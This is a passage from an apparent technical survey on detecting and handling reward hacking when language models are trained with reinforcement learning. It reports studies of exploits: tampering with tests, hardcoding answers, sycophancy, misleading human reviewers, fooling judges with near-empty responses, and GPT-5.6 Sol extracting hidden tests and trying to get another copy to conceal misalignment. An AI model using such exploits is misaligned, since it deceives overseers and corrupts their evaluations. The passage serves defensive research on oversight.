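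The developer then freezes the auditor and trains an ordinary policy on a gated reward:

$$r_{\text{gated}}(x,y) = r(x,y)\, A^{\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 2$, a response keeps 79% of its score if $A$ is 0.89 and 4% if $A$ is 0.21. A developer has to put the scores on a positive scale first, because multiplying a score of −2 by 0.04 would raise it to −0.08 and reward the exploit.

### Results and transfer

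Beigi and colleagues tested the method on sycophancy, length and coding. In the coding task, a policy could exploit the reward by writing the expected outputs into its program or tampering with the tests. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. ODIN is a reward model that uses two heads to separate length from quality.

| Method | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Length (tokens) | Code exploits | Coding problems solved |
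|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| ODIN | 48.4% | 67.2 | 192 | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| InfoRM | 43.7% | 65.2 | 206 | 36.1% | 36.0% |
| Ensemble mean | 49.8% | 66.9 | 219 | 40.6% | 36.5% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
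| ARA | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

ARA reduced all three exploits more than the other methods did and kept nearly all of PPO's gain in helpfulness. Its advantage over Adv-RM is consistent with the known weakness of methods based on disagreement.

The retrained reward model is the most useful comparison because it learned from the same hacker's responses but had no auditor. In coding, its exploit rate was 4.1 points lower than Adv-RM's, and ARA's was another 13.9 points lower. The auditor therefore seems to reduce exploits more than the hacker's examples do on their own. The pattern was similar with Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B.

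Exploits also spread between tasks. A hacker trained only on coding raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and one trained only on sycophancy raised code exploits from 4.2% to 28.3%. Beigi and colleagues measured how well auditors transfer using the AUC, the probability that an auditor rates a random genuine response above a random exploit, where 0.5 is chance. Auditors trained on sycophancy and tested on length, or the reverse, scored 0.75 to 0.77, but transfer to or from coding gave only 0.55 to 0.62.

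Even so, the auditor trained on sycophancy lowered code exploits from 61.3% to 48.2%. A KL penalty alone lowered code exploits by about 13 points in each of the three models, so much of this reduction may not come from detecting exploits. Gating multiplies every reward by a number below 1, which makes the KL penalty stronger relative to the reward.

Another experiment supports the same conclusion. When the researchers trained the auditor on randomly chosen negative examples, its average AUC was only 0.58. Gating with that auditor still lowered sycophancy to 49.2%, length to 238 tokens and code exploits to 39.6%. An auditor not much better than chance was therefore enough to achieve roughly half of ARA's improvement over plain PPO. The researchers do not report helpfulness for this version, but a penalty this indiscriminate would probably have lowered it.

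### Does the auditor detect exploits or their source?

The strongest evidence that the auditor can detect exploits comes from a test on 500 genuine responses and 500 exploits with similar proxy scores (averaging 0.91 and 0.89). The auditor gave the genuine responses an average probability of 0.89 of being genuine, and the exploits 0.21. GPT-4, which was given only the text, averaged 0.78 and 0.34. But the genuine responses came from the preference data and the exploits from the hacker, so an auditor that had only learned to recognise the hacker's style would also do well on this test. GPT-4 had not been trained on either source.

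Both groups of training examples used prompts from the same distribution, so the auditor could not rely on topic. The researchers also built a test set that reversed the usual pattern, with a low $C$ for genuine responses and a high $C$ for exploits. The average AUC fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, so the auditor does not simply measure the direction used to choose its training examples. Neither control removes differences in style between the two sources.

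Training an auditor on the hacker's responses without any filter is close to training it to recognise whether a response came from the hacker. An auditor trained this way had an AUC of 0.74, not far below the full method's 0.82. This result is hard to interpret because about 71% of the hacker's responses were verified exploits, so recognising the hacker's responses was largely the same task as recognising exploits.

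A better test would compare good and bad high-scoring responses from the same policy. For coding, hidden tests could sort them automatically, but there may be few good ones. In the researchers' plot of high-scoring coding responses, 303 were exploits and only 2 were genuine, which is too few to estimate how often the auditor would reject good code.

An auditor that recognises a response's source could still reduce exploits in training. A policy that gets more reward for resembling preferred responses will move towards them, and those responses are mostly good. But the auditor would also penalise good answers that don't resemble the existing data.

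The error rates reported for length also seem inconsistent with the reported AUC of 0.79. The auditor misclassified 4.4% of one group and 6.8% of the other. If a threshold puts the remaining 95.6% and 93.2% on the correct sides, at least $0.956 \times 0.932 = 89\%$ of random pairs with one member from each group must be in the correct order, so the AUC must be at least 0.89. The table shows the same calculation for the other tasks.

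| Task | Error rates | Lowest possible AUC | Reported AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 6.8% and 8.6% | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Length | 4.4% and 6.8% | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Coding | 5.6% and 5.2% | 0.89 | 0.84 |

These error rates and AUCs cannot describe the same auditor on the same responses. The error rates appear with an analysis of responses with proxy scores above 0.85, but Beigi and colleagues do not specify the test set for the AUCs. The AUCs most likely come from a harder or broader set, though one of the tables may contain a mistake.

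If an auditor's scores were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, an AUC of 0.82 would mean misclassifying about 26% of each. Until the discrepancy is resolved, developers are safer planning for errors on that scale and measuring them on their own policy.

The auditor also stays frozen while the policy trains, so the policy can learn to exploit it. Beigi and colleagues expect the auditor to remain reliable because it has already faced a hacker trained to evade it. In their training curves, true performance kept rising or stayed close to the proxy score. A longer run or a more capable policy might still find errors that the hacker missed. Wang and colleagues warn that evaluators and policies that adapt to each other can end up sharing blind spots instead of removing them, so the final check should come from people or tests not involved in training either one.

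## Reviewing high-scoring outputs with judges and people

Uncertainty scores, novelty scores and auditors can only flag high scores that may be false. A person or a stronger model has to examine the responses to find out whether the scores are false. No developer can check every response in a training run this way, so the result of a review depends on which responses the developer picks and how well the reviewers can judge them.

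### A review procedure

Suppose a run has produced 10,000 high-scoring rollouts since the last review, and the developer can afford to have people check 700 of them.

1. Draw the sample. It might contain 100 of the highest scores, 100 sudden jumps, 200 flagged cases and 300 rollouts chosen at random from all 10,000. "Highest" here means relative to other responses to the same prompt. A sudden jump is a prompt or task whose average score rose much more between two checkpoints than the others did.
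2. Shuffle the cases and hide the score, the checkpoint and the reason for choosing each one. Reviewers who know that a detector flagged a response will tend to find something wrong with it.
3. Have the reviewer decide whether the response does what the prompt asked, and record that decision before looking at the score or the training log.
4. For each exploit, write down its type, the task and the feature that identifies it.
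5. Search the rest of the run for that feature, starting with other rollouts on the same task.

For the fourth step, a developer can adapt the scheme of Wang and colleagues, whose survey sorts exploits into four levels.

| Level | What the policy exploits | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | Surface traits that go with high scores | Length, flattery, politeness, formatting |
| Representation | Shortcuts that the evaluator can't tell from real work | Invented reasoning, memorised solutions |
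| Evaluator | Blind spots of the reward model or judge | Manipulating the judge, concealing errors |
| Environment | Tests, tools and logs | Rewriting tests, tampering with the reward |

How to search for an exploit depends largely on its type. A script can count flattering phrases in every response of a run, and tool logs usually record edits to test files. Invented reasoning is harder to find because someone has to check the steps.

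### What a flag is worth

When exploits are rare, most flags can be wrong even if the detector is accurate. Beigi and colleagues report that their auditor misses 5.2% of exploits and wrongly flags 5.6% of good rollouts on coding tasks. If 1% of 10,000 rollouts were exploits, a detector with those error rates would flag 95 of the 100 exploits and 554 of the 9,900 good rollouts, so only 15% of its 649 flags would be right.

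In general, if $\pi$ is the share of exploits, $m$ the share of exploits that the detector misses and $f$ the share of good rollouts that it wrongly flags, then

$$P(\text{exploit} \mid \text{flag}) = \frac{\pi(1-m)}{\pi(1-m) + (1-\pi)f}$$

| Exploits among 10,000 rollouts | Correct flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right | Exploits missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 9 | 559 | 2% | 1 |
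| 100 (1%) | 95 | 554 | 15% | 5 |
| 500 (5%) | 474 | 532 | 47% | 26 |
| 2,000 (20%) | 1,896 | 448 | 81% | 104 |
| 4,000 (40%) | 3,792 | 336 | 92% | 208 |

Flags that are right 15% of the time are still useful to a reviewer, who would otherwise find about one exploit in every hundred cases. At ten minutes a case, checking all 649 flagged responses would take 108 hours, or a little over an hour for each exploit found. The flags are a poor basis for discarding responses automatically, because that would remove nearly six good responses for every exploit.

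The share of exploits also changes during a run. In Beigi and colleagues' experiments, the share of the policy's responses that combined a high score with signs of exploitation eventually reached 26% for sycophancy, 40% for length and 42% for coding. A flag from the same detector is therefore more likely to be correct as exploits become more common, and least likely to be correct when an exploit has just appeared, which is when finding it would help most.

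These error rates may be optimistic. The same paper's AUCs suggest a false-positive rate and a miss rate of about 26% each. At those rates, only 3% of flags would be correct if 1% of outputs were exploits, and 42% if 20% were.

A second signal can help a great deal if its errors are independent of the first signal's. With the original error rates, each flag then multiplies the odds of an exploit by $0.948/0.056 = 17$. Starting from odds of 1 to 99, one flag raises the probability of an exploit to 15%, and two flags raise it to 74%. But two detectors that read the same embedding will usually make some of the same mistakes, so the second flag will add less than this.

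### What a clean random sample establishes

Reviewing only flagged cases can't show how many exploits the detector missed. *EvilGenie* (2025), which benchmarks cheating by programming agents, manually checked every case that a language model or an automated test had flagged and assumed that the rest were honest. This gave a verified rate of false alarms for each detector, but only a lower bound on how often the agents cheated.

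The 300 random cases help fill this gap. If a share $p$ of rollouts are exploits, a random sample of 300 contains none with probability $(1-p)^{300}$, which is 4.9% for $p = 1\%$. A clean sample therefore puts a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the exploit rate. For a clean sample, the bound is roughly three divided by the sample size, so a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean cases. If reviewers find one exploit among the 300, the upper bound rises to about 1.6%.

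A 1% bound still allows up to 100 exploits among 10,000 rollouts. It is also weak evidence about how many exploits the detector misses. If the 300 cases come only from the 9,351 rollouts that the detector did not flag, and all are clean, those rollouts could still contain 93 exploits, compared with the 95 that the detector found. The sample would show only that the detector finds at least about half of all exploits. Showing that it missed no more than five would take several thousand reviews.

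Exploits also tend to cluster by task. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on a 35-billion-parameter open model, describes an audit of 4,352 trajectories (agent rollouts) that confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all from repeated attempts at the same task. A random sample of 300 would have had a 75% chance of missing all four. A reviewer who found one would have found the rest by checking the other attempts at that task.

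Clustering also loosens the 1% bound, which assumes that the developer draws each rollout independently. If the 300 cases are ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, and the policy exploits a vulnerable task on nearly every attempt, the sample is closer to 30 independent cases and the bound is about 10%.

### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

People are too slow to check responses while the policy trains. A strong language model that reasons before answering can judge them faster, though it is still much slower than a reward model. Xu, Lu and colleagues use such a judge only for comparisons on which their reward model lacks relevant data (*Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, 2025).

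Instead of scoring one response at a time, they train a preference model, which reads a prompt with two responses and estimates the difference in reward. This avoids the arbitrary zero of ordinary scores. The uncertainty estimate is

$$u = \sqrt{1 + \lambda\,\phi^\top \Sigma\,\phi}$$

where $\phi$ is a set of features that the researchers compute from the network's last internal state, $\Sigma$ describes how uncertain the weights on those features are, and $\lambda$ is a scaling factor. As with the Bayesian linear head, $\Sigma$ shrinks in directions that the training comparisons cover. The value of $u$ is close to 1 for familiar comparisons and rises for unfamiliar ones. It estimates epistemic uncertainty, which suits the purpose, because a better judge can't settle a comparison on which people genuinely disagree.

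If $u$ is above a threshold, the judge decides which of the two responses is better or calls a tie. The researchers convert a win to a large fixed difference in reward and a tie to zero. The policy then learns from each response's average advantage over the other responses to the same prompt. For example, suppose the preference model puts a response 1, 0.5 and 3 points ahead of three others, for an average advantage of 1.5. If the third comparison is uncertain and the judge reverses it, and a loss counts as −2.9 points, the average falls to about −0.5, so training discourages the response instead of encouraging it.

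The preference model was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on 6,766 comparisons, and the judge was DeepSeek-R1. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks when the researchers sent the judge the most uncertain comparisons and when they sent an equal number of randomly chosen ones.

| Share sent to the judge | RewardBench, most uncertain | RewardBench, random | RM-Bench, most uncertain | RM-Bench, random |
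|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| About 2% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| About 10% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| About 25% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| About 43% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
| All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

The judge also took longer on uncertain comparisons, so counting calls underestimates the time needed to judge them. Even so, choosing comparisons by uncertainty reached a given accuracy faster than choosing them at random. On RewardBench, sending the judge the most uncertain 9% of comparisons took 245 seconds and reached 89.2% accuracy. Random choice took 541 seconds and 43% of the comparisons to reach 89.1%. Judging every comparison took 1,113 seconds.

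Xu and colleagues then trained policies on about 20,000 prompts, with four responses to each. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, the policy trained without the judge won 28.1% of comparisons. Sending the judge the most uncertain 18% of training comparisons raised the win rate to 29.8%, while sending a similar share at random raised it to 28.5%. Judging the uncertain comparisons took 21,363 calls, which would take about 1.8 hours at the 200 requests a minute that the judge handled in the benchmark tests. Judging every training comparison would take nearly ten hours.

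The policies improved only slightly, and some of the improvement may be noise. Sending a random 6% of comparisons to the judge lowered the Arena-Hard result to 26.5%, although a better judge should not make training worse. Differences of one or two points could therefore come from variation between runs, or from mixing the judge's fixed rewards with the preference model's graded ones. All three policy benchmarks used language models as judges, and none counted exploits.

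Whether to call a judge depends on how much more accurate it is than the preference model on that type of case. On RM-Bench's mathematics comparisons, DeepSeek-R1 was right 95.7% of the time and the preference model 59.5%, so calling the judge was very useful on average. On safety the figures were 92.0% and 91.2%, and on RewardBench's easier chat questions the judge was slightly worse, at 95.5% against 95.8%. A developer can measure these gaps on a few hundred labelled comparisons per category to decide where to use the judge. In best-of-n sampling, a call is worthwhile only if it could change which response wins, which usually limits calls to the top few candidates.

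### Errors that never reach the judge

A router that sends outputs to the judge only when the reward model's uncertainty is high will miss errors made with low uncertainty, such as those caused by a learned length bias.

Xu and colleagues found that when the judge decided only the most uncertain 44% of RM-Bench comparisons, accuracy was 6.2 points lower than when it decided all of them. The difference came from comparisons that the preference model was relatively sure about, and it gives an idea of how many errors the model can make on such comparisons. RM-Bench is designed to pit style against content, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary prompts, but an optimised policy will also favour styles that the reward model overrates.

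Sending the judge a small random sample of the confident comparisons would reveal some of these errors. In the training run above, the preference model alone scored about 95,000 comparisons. Sampling 1% of them would add about 950 calls, increasing the judge's work by 4%. If the judge normally overturns 5% of confident comparisons, this sample would estimate that rate to within about 1.4 percentage points. A rise to 10% during training would be obvious, and the overturned cases would show what the policy had started to exploit.

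A judge can't reveal a bias it shares with the reward model, so people or tests with known answers should check some of the randomly chosen cases. Xu and colleagues suggest sending the most uncertain comparisons to human annotators as well, which would add the policy's newer kinds of response to the training data.

### How optimised responses mislead people

Human reviewers also become less reliable when a policy has trained on something close to their own judgements. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured this on two tasks with known answers. In the first, 35 people had three minutes to decide whether a model had correctly answered a question about a long passage. In the second, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could run it and write tests. Nobody told either group whether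 a response came from before or after reinforcement learning.

The researchers used two reward models for the questions. They trained one on people's judgements of similar answers and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a public site for comparing chatbots. They rewarded the programming policy for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because a pilot study had shown that reviewers mostly relied on a few simple tests.

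| Task and reward | Wrong answers approved, before | Wrong answers approved, after | All judgements wrong, before | All judgements wrong, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Reinforcement learning raised reviewers' approval by 6 to 14 percentage points but hardly improved correctness. In the programming task, reviewers spent slightly longer on the optimised programs and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more complicated control flow, and some incorrect ones passed every test the reviewers wrote. In the question-answering task, the policy's arguments for wrong answers became more consistent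 and its invented evidence more convincing.

Policies that the researchers trained on true correctness misled people far less often, which suggests that the flawed rewards caused most of the problem. The models had only 7 billion parameters, the time limits were short, and the programming reward closely matched the reviewers' habits. More time would probably help, but Wen and colleagues did not test how much.

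Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal states. Their method had almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than chance on the optimised policy's programs. A detector's success on planted exploits is therefore weak evidence that it will detect exploits that arise without deliberate training.

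A clean review is also weaker evidence if reviewers miss exploits. If they find none in 300 random cases, the upper bound on the exploit rate is 1% divided by the share of exploits they recognise. The bound is 1.9% if they approve 47.9% of exploits, as in the programming task, and 3.3% if they approve 70.2%. A developer can estimate the share recognised by mixing known exploits into the sample. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the bound is about 1.2%, though known exploits are probably easier to recognise than new ones.

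### How superficial cues mislead judges

Very little text can fool a language model judge. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) tested ten nearly empty responses, such as a lone colon or the words "Thought process:", on five sets of reasoning problems. Some judges accepted them as correct up to 80% of the time, even with a reference answer for comparison. Both general models and specialised answer checkers were vulnerable. Judges trained in the same study to resist these responses had an error rate close to zero, but a policy in training can search for other responses that fool them.

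A developer can use the same trick as a routine check by adding a few empty or irrelevant responses to every batch the judge scores. This takes very little computation, and if any of these responses pass, the judge's other verdicts need rechecking.

Judges can also have preferences that only become a problem once a policy exploits them. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied judges that score responses against a written rubric. They biased the judge by adding 0.5 to its score whenever a response had a particular trait, such as certain words, a blessing, self-praise or a specific format. They trained a 4-billion-parameter policy on instruction following or medical questions, with one bias at a time. In six of the eight runs, the policy learned to exploit the bias.

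The exploit emerged after 68 to 478 training steps. It emerged sooner when the trait had been about as common in good responses as in poor ones during the first 60 steps. When the trait had been much rarer in good responses than in poor ones, as self-praise was, the exploit took at least 460 steps to emerge. An early exploit may therefore appear in otherwise good responses. A reviewer who judges each response separately could easily approve them all without noticing that the same phrase is becoming more common as training continues.

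Testing on a different benchmark with a language model judge did not always reveal the damage. The policy trained with the self-praise bonus scored 23.7 on IFBench, a test of instruction following, compared with 33.3 for the policy trained on the unbiased judge. But it scored higher on Arena-Hard, which uses a language model judge, with 10.5 compared with 8.5. The researchers suspect that Arena-Hard's judge rewarded some of the same patterns.

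### Searching a run for an exploit

The same researchers built an automated agent for the last step of the review. It reads the prompts, responses, scores and rubrics from a training log, but not the unbiased scores or any information about the bias. It compares early and late responses, guesses which trait the policy may be exploiting, and counts that trait across checkpoints. It then repeatedly halves the interval in which the trait became common and inspects high-scoring examples. With 500 checkpoints, nine comparisons are enough to find the change if the trait grows steadily. If no guess passes the checks, the agent stops without raising an alarm.

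In the six runs with an exploit, the best version of the agent located the start of the exploit to within 20 steps on average. A general coding agent, tested with four different models, was off by 33 to 70 steps. Simpler monitors that examined each step separately missed the exploit in three of the six runs. Showing them the score did not help them find more exploits and made their estimates for the other three runs worse.

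Every run in this comparison contained an exploit, so the comparison measures how well the agent identifies when an exploit began, but not how often it would report one in a run that had none. Each run also had only one planted bias, whereas real judges have many. A developer can follow the same procedure by hand, and should confirm any suspected exploit by reading examples from before and after it appears to have started.

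### Agents scored by tests or rubrics

An agent that writes code or uses tools often gets its reward from a test suite. Tests return pass or fail without using a learned reward model, so there is no reward-model uncertainty to measure. A rubric judge can report uncertainty, but that uncertainty is not guaranteed to be higher when the judge is wrong. Reviewers therefore have to find suspicious cases by examining what the agent did.

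*Occamy-1.0* compares attempts at the same task, looking for unusually high reward after little work or for unusual tool use. The developers then check serious suspicions against the raw sequence of tool calls and the evidence the evaluator used. They found that some of their synthetic tasks were impossible. A few required image analysis through an outside service that the agent couldn't use, and the evaluator sometimes rewarded plausible invented results. A developer could test an evaluator by deliberately including a few impossible tasks, since any pass on them would be false.

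Reviewers can also keep some tests hidden from the agent and treat a program as suspect if it passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones. *EvilGenie* found this signal useful but imperfect, because an honest program can fail a hidden test and one that cheats can pass them all. Some agents also tried to cheat and still failed the visible tests. A review limited to high scores would miss those attempts, so the random sample should include some failures if the aim is to find out what the policy has learned to try.

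The base rate of reward hacking depends on the agent, ranging from 0.8% to 62.8% across models in tests by Gray Swan, an AI security company, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*. The example detector's flags would be right 12% of the time at the lowest rate and 97% at the highest. A developer who changes the policy or the tasks therefore needs a new random sample before relying on old figures for the detector's accuracy.

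### How cheating changed the measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

Reviewers also need a rule for counting the exploits they find. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI models, faced this problem when it measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer.

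Suppose a model makes 20 attempts at long tasks, solves four honestly, cheats on ten and fails six. The table shows its success rate under three counting rules, along with METR's actual results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Treatment of cheating | Success rate in the example | METR's estimate of the time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 4 of 20 (20%) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
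| Leave out | 4 of 10 (40%) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | 14 of 20 (70%) | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR considers reliable |

METR's standard rule is to count cheating as failure, which makes sense for measuring how often the model completes the task as intended. The rule can underestimate ability, because a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval is so wide. METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

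For a training run, it is better to choose the rule before the review and also report the result under the alternative rules. The result also depends on how much cheating reviewers detect, since every exploit they miss counts as an honest success. METR adds that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so part of a difference between two models may come from that wording.

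### What developers report about their own reviews

Developers' documents from 2026 offer evidence that they review training for reward hacking, but less evidence that these reviews catch most of it. The system card for Claude Opus 4.6, a report released with the model, lists investigations of reward hacking among its alignment tests (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic's later card for Claude Opus 4.8 has a section on training data review, separate from its automated behavioural tests and its monitoring of internal use. Behavioural tests give the finished model opportunities to misbehave. A review of training data complements them because it can find exploits that training rewarded but the tests' tasks would not bring out.

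*OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledges in the model's system card that the model sometimes cheats. METR reports that OpenAI found relevant incidents by extensively monitoring internal use. It also reports that OpenAI avoided training against the model's written reasoning, to avoid teaching it to hide its intentions. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

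*Occamy-1.0* reports four confirmed cases of reward hacking in 4,352 trajectories, all from one task. Its developers also isolate workspaces, restrict tool access, and audit logs, both during reinforcement learning and when they select training examples. Measuring the effect of these safeguards would require a comparison with a run that lacked them. The developers conclude that, at their model's size, reward hacking came mainly from defects in tasks and evaluation rather than from strategic deception. The four cases fit that explanation but are too few to establish it, and an audit is less likely to find exploits that the model concealed well.

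METR raises a related concern about GPT-5.6 Sol. It is somewhat reassured that the model's misbehaviour was fairly open and that OpenAI found and reported it. If future models misbehave much less, METR could become more worried, because training might have taught them to avoid detection. The incidents OpenAI shared already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* therefore includes guidance on analysing whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. The number of confirmed exploits can fall because the policy cheats less or because reviewers catch less of the cheating, and a developer can tell which only by continuing to measure how many exploits the reviewers miss.

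## What to do with a flagged score

A developer with a suspicious high score can change the reward, leave the response out of training, get more evidence about it, or stop the run. The right choice depends on how often the flags are wrong and on what the policy will learn from the response.

### What the policy learns from each choice

Suppose the policy writes four responses to one prompt. The reward model scores response A at 1, B at 2, C at 1.5 and D at 6, and a detector flags D. Many training algorithms subtract the group's average from each score to get the response's advantage. They then make responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

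| Treatment of D | Reward used for D | D's advantage | B's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the score | 6 | +3.38 | −0.63 |
| Cap scores at 3 | 3 | +1.13 | +0.13 |
| Subtract 5 points for uncertainty | 1 | −0.38 | +0.63 |
| Gate (multiply by 0.04) | 0.24 | −0.95 | +0.82 |
| Drop D from the group | none | none | +0.50 |

If D is an exploit, keeping its score reinforces it and also discourages B, the best of the other three. A cap makes the mistake smaller, but training still reinforces D. The uncertainty penalty and the gate make D less likely. Dropping D lets the policy learn from the other responses and leaves D about as common as before.

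If flagged response D is a real improvement, the penalty and the gate teach the policy to avoid it, while dropping it only delays the gain. Dropping therefore suits cases where exploits are rare and most flags are wrong. It fails once an exploit is common, because the policy will keep producing it.

| Action | Main cost | Works against | Fails against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower the reward | Slower learning of new behaviour | Responses on which the reward model has little data | Biases learned from plenty of data |
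| Drop the sample | Wasted samples | Rare exploits, broken tasks | Exploits that are already common |
| Gate the reward | Training and testing a detector | Exploits like those the detector has seen | New exploits |
| Cap the reward | Real gains above the cap | A few extreme scores | Exploits that score below the cap |
| Collect new labels | People's time and a delay | Unfamiliar responses | Flaws that the labellers miss or like |
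| Retrain the reward model | Computation and new checks | An exploit that keeps coming back | Faulty tests and tools |
| Stop the run | Any gains still to come | A fall in independently measured quality | Exploits that the chosen checkpoint already has |

### Lower confidence bounds

Lowering the reward has the clearest theory behind it. Pessimism means optimising a low plausible estimate of the reward instead of the best estimate. Let $r^*$ be the true reward, $r$ the proxy score, $u$ an uncertainty estimate and $b$ a multiplier. The lower confidence bound is

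$$r_{\text{low}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - b\,u(x,y)$$

The bound is valid if the true reward never differs from the proxy score by more than $b\,u(x,y)$, for any prompt and response. Let $J(\pi)$ be a policy's average true reward, and let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest average lower bound. Then for any other policy $\pi$,

$$J(\hat\pi) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}[r_{\text{low}}] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r_{\text{low}}] \;\ge\; J(\pi) - 2b\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[u]$$

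The first step holds because the lower bound never exceeds the true reward. The second holds because $\hat\pi$ maximises the lower bound. The third holds because the proxy score can be up to $b\,u$ below the true reward, and the penalty subtracts another $b\,u$.

The result is useful because the final term contains only the uncertainty about $\pi$'s responses, not $\hat\pi$'s. The pessimistic policy therefore does at least nearly as well as any policy whose responses have low uncertainty. With $b = 1$, if a policy has a true reward of 3 and an average uncertainty of 0.2, the pessimistic policy achieves at least 2.6. For a policy with a true reward of 5 and an average uncertainty of 3, the guarantee is only −1, which is useless.

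Rashidinejad and Tian prove a guarantee of this kind for POWER, their method for training a policy directly on preference data. They show that the trained policy performs comparably to the best policy that the data cover. They also note that developers can apply pessimism either by reducing the rewards of poorly covered responses or by keeping the policy close to the one that produced the data.

The bound has to hold for the responses that optimisation finds as well as for typical ones. If it fails for 1% of responses, a best-of-512 search will contain about five failures per prompt, and an overrated one has a good chance of being selected. A learned length bias breaks the bound more systematically, because $u$ is small while the error is large. Raising $b$ far enough to cover such errors would suppress nearly all unfamiliar responses.

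### A penalty on the whole policy

In 2024, Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, derived a bound that needs only one reward model. As with the Bayesian linear head, they calculate uncertainty from the embedding $z$:

$$u(x,y) = \sqrt{z^\top M^{-1} z}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum \big(z_w z_w^\top + z_l z_l^\top\big)$$

The reward model's error is provably at most $b\,u$ plus a constant if the network is infinitely wide and the labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. Because of the assumption about labels, the proof does not cover biased labels.

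The sum in $M$ uses the two embeddings themselves, whereas the Bayesian head uses the difference between them. Using the embeddings themselves can make the uncertainty far too small. Suppose both responses in each of 100 comparisons have a value of 3 on some feature. The comparisons then provide no information about how that feature affects preference. With $\lambda = 1$, a response with a value of 3 on this feature and zero on the rest has an uncertainty of 0.07 when calculated from $M$, but 3.0 when calculated from differences.

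What is most distinctive about the method is how it uses the uncertainty. Zhang and colleagues argue that penalising each response separately is too pessimistic, because it assumes the worst about every response at once. Their method, AdvPO, looks for the single worst set of head weights that is still plausible and applies it to all responses. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, which can be people's good answers or the starting policy's outputs. The worst plausible advantage over the reference responses is

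$$\theta^\top g \;-\; b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

where $\theta$ is the estimated head. The policy maximises this quantity minus the usual KL penalty.

For example, take two features, with $M = \mathrm{diag}(101, 2)$ and $b = 1$, and reference responses that average (0, 0). A policy writes responses with embeddings (0, 3) and (0, −3) equally often. Penalising them separately would subtract 2.12 points from each. But an error in the second feature's weight would make the reward model overrate one kind of response and underrate the other by the same amount. These errors cancel on average, so AdvPO applies no penalty. If the policy writes the first kind 80% of the time, the penalty is 1.27, and it rises to the full 2.12 if the policy writes only that kind.

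This makes the penalty depend on the direction in which the whole policy is moving. It is a poor way to flag a single response, because an isolated exploit in an unfamiliar direction hardly changes the average embedding. Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset and the Reddit summaries, and report that the uncertainty tracked the gap between proxy and true reward. They also report that AdvPO reduced overoptimisation and produced better policies in human-assisted evaluations.

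Because the reference responses answer the same prompts as the policy, taking the difference between their scores and the policy's also cancels any arbitrary offset in a prompt's scores.

### Pessimism in best-of-n sampling

A developer who only selects among samples can apply pessimism without training the policy further. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) penalise unusual responses. They train a small network on ordinary responses from the policy to predict the reward model's internal state at a chosen layer. The network's squared prediction error is small for familiar responses and larger for unusual ones. They subtract a multiple of this error from each response's score and keep the response with the highest result.

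The method needs prompts but no labels. The extra passes through the networks take about as much computation as scoring and can run in parallel with it. Yu and colleagues prove that, in a simplified linear setting, their rule beats ordinary best-of-n by an amount that grows with $\sqrt{\log n}$.

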